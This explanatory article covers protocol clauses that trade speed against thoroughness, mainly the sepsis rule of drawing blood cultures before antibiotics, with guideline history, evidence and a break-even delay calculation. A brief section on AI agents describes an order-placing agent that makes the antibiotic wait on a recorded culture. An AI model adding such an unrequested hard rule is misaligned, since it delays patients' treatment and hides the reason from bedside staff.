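# How AI agents and clinicians resolve protocol clauses that trade speed against thoroughness

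## What these clauses say and how they are built

A qualified clause is an instruction in a protocol to take a careful step first, provided it does not unduly delay an urgent one. The standard example comes from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Clinicians who suspect sepsis should draw blood for a culture, a test that identifies the microbe, before giving the first dose of antibiotic, as long as this does not delay the antibiotic much. Stroke care, aviation and firefighting have similar clauses. The person following the protocol has to decide how much delay is too much. Language models, AI systems that read and write text, face the same decision when someone gives them such a protocol and asks what to do next.

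Suppose a 71-year-old man arrives at an emergency department feverish and confused, with a blood pressure of 84 over 50. The doctor suspects that a kidney infection has reached his blood. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, reports about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths from it each year. This man may already have septic shock, in which the circulation fails and the risk of death is higher. He needs an antibiotic soon, but nobody yet knows which microbe is making him ill, so the doctor chooses an empirical antibiotic, a drug or pair of drugs broad enough to cover the likely microbes before any laboratory result is available.

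For the blood culture, a nurse draws about 10 mL of blood per bottle, generally from two sites on the body. The laboratory keeps the bottles warm until any microbes in the blood have multiplied enough for staff to identify them and test drugs against them. Final results typically take 48 to 72 hours, according to *On-site blood culture incubation shortens the time to knowledge of positivity*, so the culture doesn't help the man in his first hour. Later, if the first drug turns out to be a poor match, the result can prompt a lifesaving switch, as *Contribution of Laboratory Centralisation to Delays in Blood Culture Handling* points out. If the first drug was broader than necessary, the doctor can move to a narrower one.

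The order of the two steps matters because the antibiotic can kill or weaken the bacteria that the laboratory hopes to grow, within minutes to hours of the first dose. If nothing then grows in the bottle, it is hard to tell whether the man had no bacteria in his blood or the drug had already acted on them. Mearelli, Barbati and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Mid-Regional Proadrenomedullin in the Differential Diagnosis*, cite four studies on the subject, three of which found that antibiotics lowered the yield of blood cultures in septic patients.

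### The five parts

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a joint effort of the Society of Critical Care Medicine and its European counterpart, has published guidelines since 2004. Its 2012 panel wrote the fullest version of the clause, recommending cultures before antimicrobials (a term that also covers antifungal drugs) "if such cultures do not cause significant delay (>45 min)". The recommendation contains four of the clause's five parts.

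The careful step is taking cultures, and the number and type of samples are negotiable. The 2012 panel wanted at least two sets of blood cultures, plus samples from other likely sources such as urine or spinal fluid. The 2016 panel excluded samples that need an invasive procedure such as bronchoscopy or open surgery. A doctor who is short of time can often take fewer samples instead of skipping cultures altogether.

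The urgent step is the first dose of antimicrobial, which has its own deadline that depends on the patient. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) call for treatment immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition, in septic shock and in probable or definite sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, clinicians may first investigate quickly, then treat within three hours if they still suspect infection. Taking the culture rarely makes it hard to meet the three-hour deadline, but it can make it hard to meet the one-hour deadline.

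The default order is to take the culture and then give the drug, and it applies unless someone has a reason to depart from it. Without a default, a clause would only list two good things to do.

The next part is the limit, the delay beyond which the urgent step goes first. In the 2012 wording, it applies only to the delay that the culture adds. Suppose the nurse needs 20 minutes to find a vein and the pharmacy needs 25 minutes to prepare the antibiotic. If both start at once, the culture adds no delay. If the drug is ready after five minutes, the same 20-minute draw delays it by 15. The 2012 panel also set a goal of treatment within an hour of recognition. A team that delayed the drug by the full 45 minutes would miss that goal unless the drug had been ready within 15 minutes of recognition. The 45 minutes therefore make sense as an outer limit but not as a target.

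The fifth part is the person who judges whether the delay has reached the limit, but the clause does not name anyone. In most hospitals, the knowledge needed is split among the nurse, who knows how the veins look, the pharmacist, who knows when the drug will be ready, and the doctor, who has the best idea of how fast the patient is getting worse. The 2012 panel did write that its recommendations could not replace the clinician's own decision-making, and the emphasis on judgment has since grown. In *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a review of the campaign's one-hour checklist, De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues (2026) find that the 2026 guideline puts more weight on clinical judgment than on finishing every item within the hour.

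### The wording from 2012 to 2026

| Edition | Order | Limit | Strength and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cultures before antimicrobials | "Significant delay (>45 min)", in the recommendation itself | Strong, low-quality evidence |
| 2016 | Cultures before antimicrobials | "No substantial delay" in the recommendation, with 45 minutes as an example in the rationale | Best practice statement, without a grade |
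| 2021 | Cultures before antimicrobials, carried over from 2016 | "No substantial delay (i.e. < 45 min)", in a rationale only | Best practice statement, not updated |
| 2026 | Cultures "as soon as possible and ideally before" antimicrobials | No number; according to the rationale, cultures should not delay treatment | Strong, low-certainty evidence |

In 2012 the panel used 45 minutes to define a significant delay, but its printed rationale contains no calculation to support the figure. In 2016 the panel called 45 minutes only "an example of what may be considered" no substantial delay. In 2021 the next panel repeated the clause with "i.e." before the number, making it a definition again. The 2026 version omits the number.

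The condition also moved. In 2012 and 2016 it was part of the recommendation itself. The 2026 recommendation has only the word "ideally", and the warning about delay is in the explanatory text below, where Prescott and colleagues write that cultures should not hold up antimicrobials, "particularly in patients with hypotension" (low blood pressure). The list of recommendations on the society's website omits that text, so a clinician who works from the list, or a programmer who pastes it into an AI system, sees the preferred order but not what should override it.

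The 2026 panel labeled the recommendation strong, which in its grading system means that most if not all patients in that situation should receive the intervention. It did so because sepsis has a high death rate and getting the right drug is important, though it rated the certainty of the evidence as low because few studies have directly measured whether blood cultures help patients. The recommendation to treat septic shock within an hour is also strong, and the certainty of its evidence is very low. Both recommendations use the words "we recommend" and neither has good evidence, so the grades don't help a doctor who cannot do both steps on time.

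The word "ideally" makes the order of the steps flexible, but the doctor must still take cultures. A doctor who gives the man his antibiotic first and draws blood five minutes later has still collected cultures as soon as possible, but one who forgets the cultures has not followed the recommendation. Past the limit, the careful step comes second and usually keeps some of its value.

### Rules that look similar

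An absolute rule would read "draw cultures before antibiotics", with no exceptions. It works well until the nurse cannot find a vein, and a patient whose blood pressure is falling has to wait for antibiotics until the search is over.

A clause with a fixed time cap allows an exception once a set time has passed. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) comes close to this in its guidance, which says that staff should give the antimicrobials if they cannot obtain cultures "promptly (45 minutes)". The campaign's 2016 panel had offered the same figure as an example. ICMR counts the time it takes to get the cultures, whereas the 2012 panel counted the delay to the drug. These measures can lead to different decisions when the pharmacy is slow. If cultures take 50 minutes and the drug takes 40 minutes to arrive, the cultures exceed the cap but delay the drug by only ten minutes.

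Two rules can also contradict each other. *Surviving Sepsis 2018* (2018), the campaign's one-hour checklist, says that cultures "must be obtained before antibiotic administration". Two sentences later, it says that antibiotic therapy "should not be delayed in order to obtain blood cultures". A nurse can easily follow both instructions if the patient has good veins, but otherwise has to break one of them. A reader can treat the later sentence as an exception to the earlier one, which yields a qualified clause with an allowed delay of zero. Another reader might conclude that cultures come first because "must" is stronger than "should". The first reading seems closer to what the writers wanted, since the later sentence addresses the conflict, but the text doesn't settle the question. A qualified clause differs from such a pair because its writers have decided in advance which step gives way.

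### Vague limits and numeric limits

A limit such as "no substantial delay" fits cases its writers did not foresee, whereas any fixed number is too long for some patients and too short for others. A 45-minute cap permits a long wait for a man whose blood pressure is falling. A stable patient with a suspected heart valve infection might reasonably wait 50 minutes, because cultures are positive far more often than in sepsis generally and the result may determine weeks of treatment. Clinicians seem to make this adjustment without being told to. Mearelli and colleagues report that when blood is difficult to draw, as in shock, staff give the antibiotic priority. The 2026 rationale supports this habit by specifically mentioning low blood pressure. Its limit has no number, but the acceptable delay is shorter for sicker patients.

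Because the wording is vague, careful readers come away with different rules. De Pascale and colleagues, in their review, take the 2026 guideline to mean that sampling should not cause "clinically meaningful delays". Their reading deserves some weight because one of them, Massimo Antonelli, co-chaired the guideline. *Sepsis*, another review of the same guideline, puts cultures first "provided that this does not delay treatment", with no allowance for small delays. Suppose that drawing the man's blood would postpone his antibiotic by six minutes. The nurse would give the antibiotic first under the stricter reading in *Sepsis*, but would draw the blood first under the other reading if six minutes is not a clinically meaningful delay. It probably is not, although the man's low blood pressure makes even that arguable.

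Readers of the earlier editions diverged further. *Sepsis in Burns*, a 2021 review, reported that blood cultures "became secondary" in the recent update of the guidelines. The 2021 panel had called the culture-first recommendation "as valid as before", but only in a paragraph of rationale. The clause had no numbered recommendation of its own, so a reader who went by the numbered items could easily conclude that the panel had dropped it.

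A number would have prevented some of this. Two people can agree on whether 45 minutes have passed, and an auditor can check later from the patient's record. They still have to agree on when the clock starts and what it measures, and the difference between the ICMR and 2012 wordings shows how easily those definitions can change. The 2016 compromise combines a vague phrase with an illustrative number, but its history suggests that the number tends to replace the phrase, because people remember and copy numbers.

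### Where an AI agent comes in

Prescott and colleagues mention artificial intelligence as a tool for early screening and prediction of sepsis, and De Pascale and colleagues expect it to support clinical decisions more broadly. An agent here is a language model that takes actions in sequence, such as ordering tests and treatments, and receives their results. How much of the clause it must apply depends on the job people give it.

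An agent that only advises leaves the clinician to judge the limit, and it has only the information the clinician has typed. If the clinician doesn't mention that two nurses have already failed to find a vein, the agent cannot estimate the added delay. The useful answer is then to send for the antibiotic now, try to draw the cultures in the meantime, and give the drug when it arrives, whether or not the cultures have been drawn.

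An agent that places orders in a hospital's computer system depends on people to carry them out. It can enter the culture and antibiotic orders at the same time and let staff handle them in parallel, which respects the default sequence without making anyone wait. But it can cause harm if it sets the antibiotic order to become active only after someone has recorded the culture as drawn. That setting turns a qualified clause into an absolute rule, and the nurse at the bedside may not find out why the drug has not come.

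In a simulation, the agent treats an imaginary patient and is the only judge of the limit. The choices it faces depend largely on how the developers built the software. If a blood culture is instantaneous, the agent never faces the trade-off, and drawing blood first is always right. If the agent can do only one thing at a time, it can't run both steps together, which is often the best option in a real emergency department.

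## What delay costs and what a blood culture is worth in sepsis

Drawing the blood culture first may delay treatment for the man with the suspected kidney infection, but giving the antibiotic first may make the culture result unusable. Researchers have measured fairly well how much a culture misses when it is drawn after the antibiotic, but they have measured the harm of a late antibiotic less well. With some assumptions about how useful culture results are, these measurements give a break-even delay, the added delay at which the expected harm of waiting equals the expected benefit of the culture. On plausible numbers, it is about five minutes in septic shock and about half an hour without shock, and there are reasons to think both figures are too long.

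### How much a late culture misses

The best measurement of how antibiotics affect blood culture results comes from seven emergency departments in Canada and the United States. *Blood Culture Results Before and After Antimicrobial Administration in Patients* (Cheng, Stenstrom and colleagues, 2019) enrolled adults with sepsis who had either a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90 or a high blood lactate level, another marker of severe illness. Staff drew cultures, started the antibiotic, and drew more cultures from the same patients a median of 70 minutes after the first dose. Of the 325 patients, 102 (31.4%) had a positive culture before the antibiotic and 63 (19.4%) had one after it, a fall of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 18.6). Prescott and colleagues rely on this study when they warn in the 2026 guideline that giving antibiotics earlier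 may reduce the yield of cultures.

The design is strong because it compares two samples from the same patient. The source of the infection, the species of bacterium and the patient's age are the same in both, so none of them can explain the fall. Chance could explain some of it, since bacteria may be in the blood at one moment and absent an hour later. But chance should produce changes in both directions, and 43 patients went from positive to negative while only four went the other way. A small bias remains because staff at two of the hospitals drew two sets of cultures before the antibiotic and only one after it, which would lower the later yield even if the drug did nothing.

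Cheng and colleagues also report that the later cultures had a sensitivity of 52.9%. This figure describes the same patients as the 12-point fall, though it sounds much worse. Of the 102 patients with a positive first culture, 54 had all the same organisms in the second. Including cultures from other sites, such as urine, sputum and wounds, raised the number to 69. A urine sample might therefore identify the bacterium infecting the man in the example even if his blood culture fails.

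Other researchers have compared different patients. Scheer, Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of pathogen detection in blood cultures of severe sepsis*, analyzed cultures from intensive care patients in Greifswald, Germany. Around the onset of sepsis, 33.8% of cultures were positive without antibiotics and 19.2% during treatment. Tabah, Lipman and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit*, describe a later study by the same group, in which 50.6% of patients had a positive culture if they had not yet received antibiotics, against 27.7% if they had. (The review gives the total as 599 patients, but the two groups, of 154 and 405, add up to 559.)

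That gap of 23 points is almost twice the one in the North American study, and it is harder to interpret. Intensive care patients who are already taking an antibiotic when sepsis begins have often been treated for an earlier infection. The new infection may have a different source and involve different bacteria, and either could change the yield regardless of the drug. Cheng and colleagues also point out that some of the later cultures were taken as much as 36 hours after treatment began, which is much longer than the delay a nurse considers when deciding whether to draw blood before giving the antibiotic. The German data include 35 patients with cultures from both before and after the antibiotic. The number with a positive result fell from 20 to nine, which supports the paired result, though 35 patients are too few to say how large the loss is.

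For someone applying a qualified clause, the important question is how quickly the yield falls. Cheng and colleagues divided their patients by the time of the second draw:

| Second draw, after the first dose | Patients | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 124 | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| 61 to 120 minutes | 140 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
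| 121 to 240 minutes | 52 | 40.4% | 19.2% |

The number of positive patients fell by about 31% in the second row, 40% in the third and 52% in the last, so the loss seems to grow with time. The first row has only nine patients. One had a positive culture, and even that patient's second culture missed one of the organisms found in the first. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the first half hour, the period that matters most when a nurse is having trouble finding a vein.

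Records from an emergency department in Florida cover that period better, though they compare different patients. Among septic patients, 24.3% of those cultured in the hour before the antibiotic had a positive result, compared with 22.6% in the hour after. The average over the next five hours was 9.1%. Nurses wrote the collection times on the bottles by hand, so some cultures may be counted in the wrong hour. The Florida figures suggest a smaller early loss than the North American ones do, but both are compatible with a very small loss in the first ten minutes.

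### What an hour of delay costs

Researchers can't ethically make patients in septic shock wait for antibiotics, so most of the evidence on delay comes from hospital records. *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues, 2017) covers 35,000 patients from 21 emergency departments in Northern California, all of whom received an antibiotic within six hours of registering. After adjustment for age, other diseases, vital signs in the first hour, laboratory results and the hospital, the odds of dying in hospital rose by 9% for each hour between registration and the first antibiotic.

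The effect of a 9% rise in the odds of death depends on the starting risk. In the mildest group, patients with sepsis, 3.9% died, and multiplying their odds by 1.09 raises the risk to about 4.2%. Liu and colleagues report an absolute increase per hour of 0.3 percentage points for sepsis, 0.4 for severe sepsis and 1.8 for septic shock, where 26% of patients died. If the delay itself causes the extra deaths, about 18 more patients would die for every 1,000 in shock who each waited an extra hour.

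The California data group patients by older definitions, under which "sepsis" includes infected patients whose organs were working normally. The current definition requires organ failure, so the severe sepsis group is closer to what doctors now call sepsis without shock, and 0.4 may be a better figure than 0.3. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The 0.3 figure has a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.6, and the 1.8 figure has one of 0.8 to 3.0.

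New York has required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols since 2013, and the reports they send to the state provide a second large-scale estimate of the effect of delay. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, analyzed 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals and found that the odds of death rose by 4% for each hour before antibiotics were given. The odds rose by 7% per hour among the sickest patients, who needed vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and by 1% among the others, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

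Older estimates were much higher. *The Timing of Early Antibiotics* describes an influential analysis by Kumar and colleagues of 2,154 patients in septic shock between 1989 and 2004, more than half of whom died. *The early antibiotic therapy in septic patients*, a review, reports that survival in that analysis fell by 7.6% per hour of delay. But the median patient waited six hours for antibiotics after their blood pressure fell, much longer than most patients now wait, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of a delay from the tenth minute to the twentieth.

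### Confounding by severity

Doctors treat the sickest patients first, so patients who get antibiotics quickly often die at a higher rate than those who wait, even if quick treatment helps. Statisticians call this confounding by severity. In the California data, 11.4% of patients treated in the first hour died, compared with 9.5% of those treated in the second. Liu and colleagues found that earlier treatment was associated with fewer deaths only after they adjusted for how ill the patients were.

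Risk adjustment works only if the records include what the doctor saw, and sometimes they don't. *Implementation of earlier antibiotic administration in patients with severe sepsis*, a Japanese study, reports a mortality of 28.0% among patients treated within an hour and 20.2% among those treated in the second hour. Risk adjustment barely narrowed the gap, to 28.7% and 21.6%. The doctors probably hurried for patients who looked worse than their laboratory values suggested, since it is very unlikely that prompt antibiotics killed seven patients in every hundred.

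The bias can also go the other way, making delay look more harmful than it is. An old man who is confused but has no fever may wait for hours because nobody suspects sepsis, and he may be more likely to die for reasons unrelated to the wait. A hospital that is slow with antibiotics may also be slow with everything else. A result from New York counts somewhat against this last explanation. According to NEJM Journal Watch, patients who received their intravenous fluids later were no more likely to die. If slow hospitals were simply worse, later fluids should also have been linked to more deaths. The evidence is modest, since fluids can also do harm.

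Pak, Young and colleagues, in *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, list four weaknesses that influential studies often share. They adjust for too few patient characteristics, include patients with very long delays, combine sepsis with septic shock, and assume that every hour of delay does equal harm. The last assumption matters a great deal for a qualified clause, because a straight line through the data would assign some harm to each of the first four hours even if deaths didn't rise until the fifth. In records from four Utah hospitals, hospital deaths did not increase until the fifth hour. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* likewise reports no advantage of the first hour over the second. Compared with waiting more than three hours, the risk of death was 15% lower for patients treated in the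 first hour and 18% lower for those treated in the second.

### The randomized trial and the disagreement

Random assignment removes confounding by severity, because chance decides who is treated early. *Towards Understanding the Effective Use of Antibiotics for Sepsis* describes the Dutch PHANTASi trial, which randomized 2,672 patients with suspected sepsis to receive antibiotics either in the ambulance or after arrival at the hospital. The ambulance group got them a median of 96 minutes earlier, but their survival was no better. *Randomised feasibility study of prehospital recognition and antibiotics for emergency patients*, a report on a similar British trial, notes that PHANTASi included sepsis of all severities and that only 8% of its patients died within 28 days.

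At 0.3 or 0.4 points per hour, 96 minutes should lower mortality by roughly half a percentage point. With 2,672 patients and a mortality of 8%, the trial could measure the difference between the groups only to within about two points either way, so it cannot distinguish the California estimate from no effect. It is evidence against a large benefit in ordinary sepsis, such as the 7.6% per hour from Kumar's patients, but it cannot show whether there is one in shock.

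Experts mostly agree that septic shock calls for immediate antibiotics. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, a Korean study of 3,035 patients, reports that treatment within an hour was associated with 34% lower odds of death in septic shock. In patients without shock, the odds were 15% lower, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) argued in a position paper that the American quality measure for sepsis should be limited to septic shock, where it considers the evidence for immediate antibiotics strongest.

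Doctors disagree about how quickly to treat suspected sepsis in patients without shock. Those who accept the California figure can reasonably argue that 0.3 percentage points per hour adds up to many deaths across millions of patients. Others distrust the figure and point out that many people with suspected sepsis turn out to have something else, and that a rushed diagnosis exposes them to drugs they don't need. Tabah and colleagues describe a study of surgical intensive care patients without shock in which mortality was lower when doctors waited for evidence of infection before treating. The study compared one period with another, so other changes between the two could explain the difference. *Prehospital Administration of Antibiotics for Patients with Suspected Severe Infection*, a recent systematic review, concludes that earlier data did not consistently show fewer deaths from faster treatment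 in patients without shock.

None of this supports delaying antibiotics without a reason. Collecting a blood culture is a reason, and the remaining question is how long a delay it justifies.

### The break-even delay

The benefit of drawing the culture first comes through a chain of events. The early draw has to find a bacterium that a later draw would have missed. The result has to change the treatment, and the change has to save the patient's life. Multiplying the probabilities gives the expected benefit in survival, and dividing by the harm per hour turns it into time:

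**Break-even delay = (yield lost × share of positive results that change treatment × survival gain from the change) ÷ extra mortality per hour**

If the 12-point fall is the yield lost by drawing cultures late, 10,000 patients would have 1,200 fewer positive results. If a quarter of those results, 300, would have changed the treatment, and each change raised the chance of survival by five percentage points, losing them would lead to 15 more deaths, lowering survival by 0.15 percentage points. In septic shock, an hour of delay lowers survival by 1.8 points, which is 180 more deaths among the 10,000, or three per minute. The break-even delay is therefore five minutes. Without shock, an hour of delay leads to 30 more deaths, and the break-even delay is 30 minutes.

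The yield lost and the mortality per hour come from data, but the quarter and the five points are assumptions. If half of the positive results changed treatment, rather than a quarter, the benefit would double to 0.30 points and the break-even delays would become ten minutes and an hour.

*The early antibiotic therapy in septic patients* cites a meta-analysis in which doctors had to give ten patients an appropriate antibiotic instead of an inappropriate one to prevent one death. That is a survival gain of ten percentage points, twice the assumed value. However, the meta-analysis compared drugs given in the first 48 hours, and a culture result often arrives near the end of that period or later, when some of the damage is already done.

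The randomized trial MERINO gives a similar figure for one group of infections. Tabah and colleagues report that it enrolled 391 patients with certain drug-resistant bacteria in their blood, and that 12.3% of those given piperacillin–tazobactam died, against 3.7% of those given meropenem. In the North American culture study, about 60% of patients received piperacillin–tazobactam as part of their first treatment. If one of them had such a resistant infection, a culture result that prompted a switch to meropenem could have raised that patient's chance of survival by more than eight percentage points.

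But few patients are in that position. At the Florida hospital, no more than 10% of the bacteria recovered were resistant to every antibiotic the patient had received. Doctors may change the treatment for many other patients, but often only to a narrower drug, which does little for those patients' survival. If one positive result in ten leads to a lifesaving change, rather than the assumed quarter, and the gain is ten points, the benefit is 0.12 points. This is close to the original answer because the two corrections nearly cancel.

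| Input changed | Benefit of culture first, in points of survival | Break-even delay in shock | Break-even delay without shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (12 points, one quarter, 5 points) | 0.15 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Half of positive results change treatment | 0.30 | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| One tenth of positive results change treatment | 0.06 | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Late draw loses 1.7 points of yield, as in Florida's first hour | 0.02 | Under 1 minute | 4 minutes |
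| No later culture, so all 31.4 points are lost | 0.39 | 13 minutes | 79 minutes |

The 30-minute figure is also flawed because it combines data from two kinds of patient. The 12-point loss comes from people with low blood pressure or high lactate, while the 0.3 points per hour come from people who were much less ill. Milder cases have fewer positive results to lose. Prescott and colleagues put the share of positive blood cultures at 10% to 20% in sepsis generally and at 50% or more in septic shock, and *Evaluation of ambulance blood cultures in patients with suspected sepsis* cites a rate as low as 11.4% in emergency departments.

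To allow for this, the calculation can apply the same proportional loss, about 38%, to each group. For patients without shock, a starting rate of 15% then gives a loss of 5.7 percentage points and a break-even delay of about 14 minutes. For patients in shock, a starting rate of 50% gives a loss of 19 points and a break-even delay of about eight minutes. The sicker patients still have less time, but the difference is much smaller than the one between five and 30 minutes.

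The mortality estimates add more uncertainty than any of this. With the benefit held at 0.15 points, the ends of the California confidence intervals give a break-even delay of between three and 11 minutes for patients in shock. For patients without shock, the range is 15 minutes to 15 hours, so the harm of a short delay may be close to zero. Both ranges also assume that harm builds up evenly over time, which researchers cannot check using hospital records.

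Even so, the 45-minute wait that earlier guidelines allowed looks too long in septic shock. At the California rate, it lowers survival by 1.35 percentage points, nine times the estimated benefit of the culture. Doubling both assumptions raises the break-even delay to only 20 minutes. Without shock, 45 minutes is somewhat too long under the original assumptions but comfortably acceptable if either one is doubled.

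The formula counts only the patient's survival, so it also leaves out other benefits of a culture, which can let a doctor stop an unnecessary drug, avoid side effects and slow the spread of resistance. It leaves out the harm from contaminated cultures too, which can lead to treatment for an infection the patient doesn't have. In the North American study, ten of the 112 patients whose first cultures grew something had only contaminants, typically skin bacteria that got into the bottle. Someone who puts a high value on sparing antibiotics could defend a longer wait in a stable patient, but it would be much harder to defend if the patient's blood pressure were falling.

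### When the culture comes just after the antibiotic

The calculation so far compares a culture taken before the antibiotic with one taken about 70 minutes after it. A doctor who gives the antibiotic first can ask for the culture a few minutes later, and the loss is then probably well below 12 points. If it is closer to the 1.7 points in the Florida records, delaying the antibiotic to take a culture first is justified for less than a minute in patients with shock and for about four minutes in those without it.

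Another reason to expect a short break-even delay is that starting the antibiotic shortly before the blood is drawn does little harm to the culture. Suppose the antibiotic is ready, the man already has a line in his arm for it, and the nurse needs ten minutes to draw blood from another vein. Waiting for the blood would delay the drug by ten minutes, which would do him little harm. But starting the drug now would give it only those ten minutes to act on the bacteria before the nurse has the blood.

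If culture yield fell steadily, reaching a 12-point loss at 70 minutes, it would fall by about ten points per hour. With the assumed quarter and five points, that would lower survival by 0.13 points per hour, less than the 0.3 points lost by waiting an hour without shock and far less than the 1.8 points lost in shock. Giving the antibiotic first would then be better however long the draw took. Drawing the culture first could still be better if the drug does most of its damage to the culture in the first few minutes, which no study has measured well. It could also be better without shock, though not in shock, if both assumed values were twice as large.

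All this depends on someone drawing the later culture. *Influence of pathogen and focus of infection on procalcitonin values* includes data on 6,561 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock at 40 hospitals. Staff drew cultures before the first antibiotic dose for 3,438 patients and after it for 1,857. The other 1,266 had no blood cultures at the onset of sepsis. Among patients who had no culture before the first dose, about 60% had one afterward and about 40% had none. Staff may not have thought of a culture for some of those patients, rather than postponing it. But on a ward where postponed cultures are often never drawn, the last row of the table is the relevant one, and waiting up to 13 minutes for a culture when a patient is in shock could be justified.

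For the man with a blood pressure of 84 over 50, delaying the antibiotic for a six-minute blood draw would lower his chance of survival by about 0.18 points. Drawing the culture first would raise it by 0.15 points if the alternative were a draw 70 minutes later, so the two effects nearly cancel. But a nurse is beside him and will have the blood in six minutes anyway, so the culture loses much less by coming second, and the antibiotic should go first.

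## Applying a clause step by step

When a doctor first suspects sepsis, the antibiotic is usually still in a cabinet or the pharmacy, and a nurse can use the wait to draw blood. The clause forces a choice only if the blood takes longer than the drug, so much of the work of applying it is estimating times. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Name the purpose of the culture and of the antibiotic.
2. Ask whether the two can run side by side.
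3. Estimate the added delay.
4. Judge how unstable the patient is.
5. Fix a stopping time before starting.
6. Act.
7. If the culture did not come first, get it as soon as possible.
8. Record the reason.

### Purpose and parallel work

The antibiotic treats the man now, and the culture guides his later treatment. A doctor who keeps both purposes in mind is less likely to treat "urgent" as permission to skip every other step. The sign of that mistake is an antibiotic order with no culture order. A step conflicts with urgency only if it delays the antibiotic, and collecting a urine sample rarely does. For a man with a suspected kidney infection, urine may be the better sample. Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2025), in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, cite a yield of over 95% for urine cultures in such infections, compared with 20% to 50% for blood cultures.

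Haste may not be the main reason staff fail to take blood cultures. Berninghausen, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Deficits in blood culture collection in the emergency department*, found that 197 of 1,143 sepsis patients in three German emergency departments had no blood culture. Patients with low blood pressure were no more likely to go without one than those with normal blood pressure, but patients with a fever were much less likely to. Staff seem to have missed cultures mostly when the infection was less obvious. However, the study left out patients who went straight to intensive care, who were the most likely to have been treated in a rush.

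Two people can usually do the steps at the same time, one drawing blood while the other gets the drug. The typical mistake is to finish the culture before ordering the antibiotic, which appears in the record as an antibiotic order timed later than the blood draw. *The impact of a sepsis performance improvement program in the emergency department* (Schinkel, Holleman and colleagues, 2022) reports median times of 24 minutes to the blood culture and 66 minutes to the antibiotic at an Amsterdam hospital that set up a sepsis response team. Of the 97 patients who had both in the emergency department, 86 had the culture first. A gap of about 40 minutes leaves plenty of time to draw blood, but medians for groups of patients can't show how often staff had an antibiotic ready and held it until the culture was drawn.

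Doing steps in parallel also depends on who is free. For *Clinician perspectives on blood culture practice and diagnostic stewardship*, Thomas, Watson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 doctors and nurses in regional Western Australia, where emergency departments had no staff assigned to draw blood. Some described patients getting antibiotics before anyone had collected the cultures a doctor had ordered. They thought it helped when nurses could start cultures without waiting for a doctor's order.

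### The added delay

Let C be the minute at which the cultures are finished and A the minute at which the antibiotic is ready to give. Then:

**Added delay = max(0, C − A)**

The "max" takes the larger of the two numbers, so the added delay is zero whenever the cultures finish first.

The usual mistake is to count the test's whole duration as delay. At a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, the median time from antibiotic order to delivery was 42.5 minutes for "stat" (immediate) orders and 51 minutes for routine ones, according to *Reducing Time to Antibiotic Delivery in Pediatric Patients with Suspected Sepsis*. Even a slow blood draw would usually fit into that wait. A note such as "cultures would take 20 minutes, so not done" is a sign of this mistake because it omits when the drug would have arrived.

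The delay can also be undercounted. Suppose one nurse does everything, taking six minutes to draw the blood and then eight to prepare the drug. The cultures delay the drug by six minutes, because it is ready at minute 14 instead of minute 8. Counting from minute 14 would miss this delay, since the cultures are already done by then. A therefore has to be the minute when the antibiotic would have been ready if nobody had drawn cultures.

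"Ready to give" also means the patient has a working line into a vein. *Is the intraosseous access route fast and efficacious* cites average times of 2.5 to 13 minutes for placing one, and up to 30 minutes in patients with difficult veins. Drawing blood for a culture also requires finding a vein, so these figures give a rough idea of C as well. If the patient has no line, difficult veins delay both C and A, so the added delay may be small even though both are late.

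### Instability and the stopping time

The next step is to judge how much added delay the patient can tolerate. The Society of Critical Care Medicine lists features that suggest unstable shock: severely reduced blood pressure, mottled skin, an ashen appearance, blue lips or low oxygen, a fast heartbeat and altered mental state. The list is meant for deciding when to give both fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but it works equally well as a quick check here. The man has low blood pressure and is confused, which is enough to treat him as unstable even if the confusion turns out to have another cause. The mistake at this step is to apply one limit to everyone. A team that quotes 45 minutes without looking at the patient is probably making this mistake.

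In septic shock, the break-even delay is about five minutes, or close to zero if someone will draw the cultures right after the dose. The stopping time for this man is therefore the moment the antibiotic is ready. For a stable patient it is later, at A plus the team's chosen limit.

Waiting for cultures makes sense only if the nurse expects to finish them within the limit. Suppose a hospital allows a five-minute delay when a patient is in shock, the antibiotic is ready at minute 8, and the nurse expects to finish the cultures at minute 20. The team should give the drug at minute 8, because waiting until minute 13 and then giving up would delay it by five minutes and still leave no culture drawn before it. If the nurse does expect to finish in time, stopping at the limit protects the patient in case the estimate is wrong.

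Without a stopping time, staff may keep trying because each new attempt seems likely to take only another minute or two. A third or fourth attempt while the antibiotic is ready is a sign that this is happening. *Poor Compliance with Sepsis Guidelines in a Tertiary Care Children's Hospital* describes a similar problem with placing lines. The hospital's guideline called for access within 15 minutes, and for staff to consider a needle into the bone after one failed attempt at a vein. Of 43 children, only two got the bone needle, and four had a third attempt at a vein. The median time to access was 48.5 minutes.

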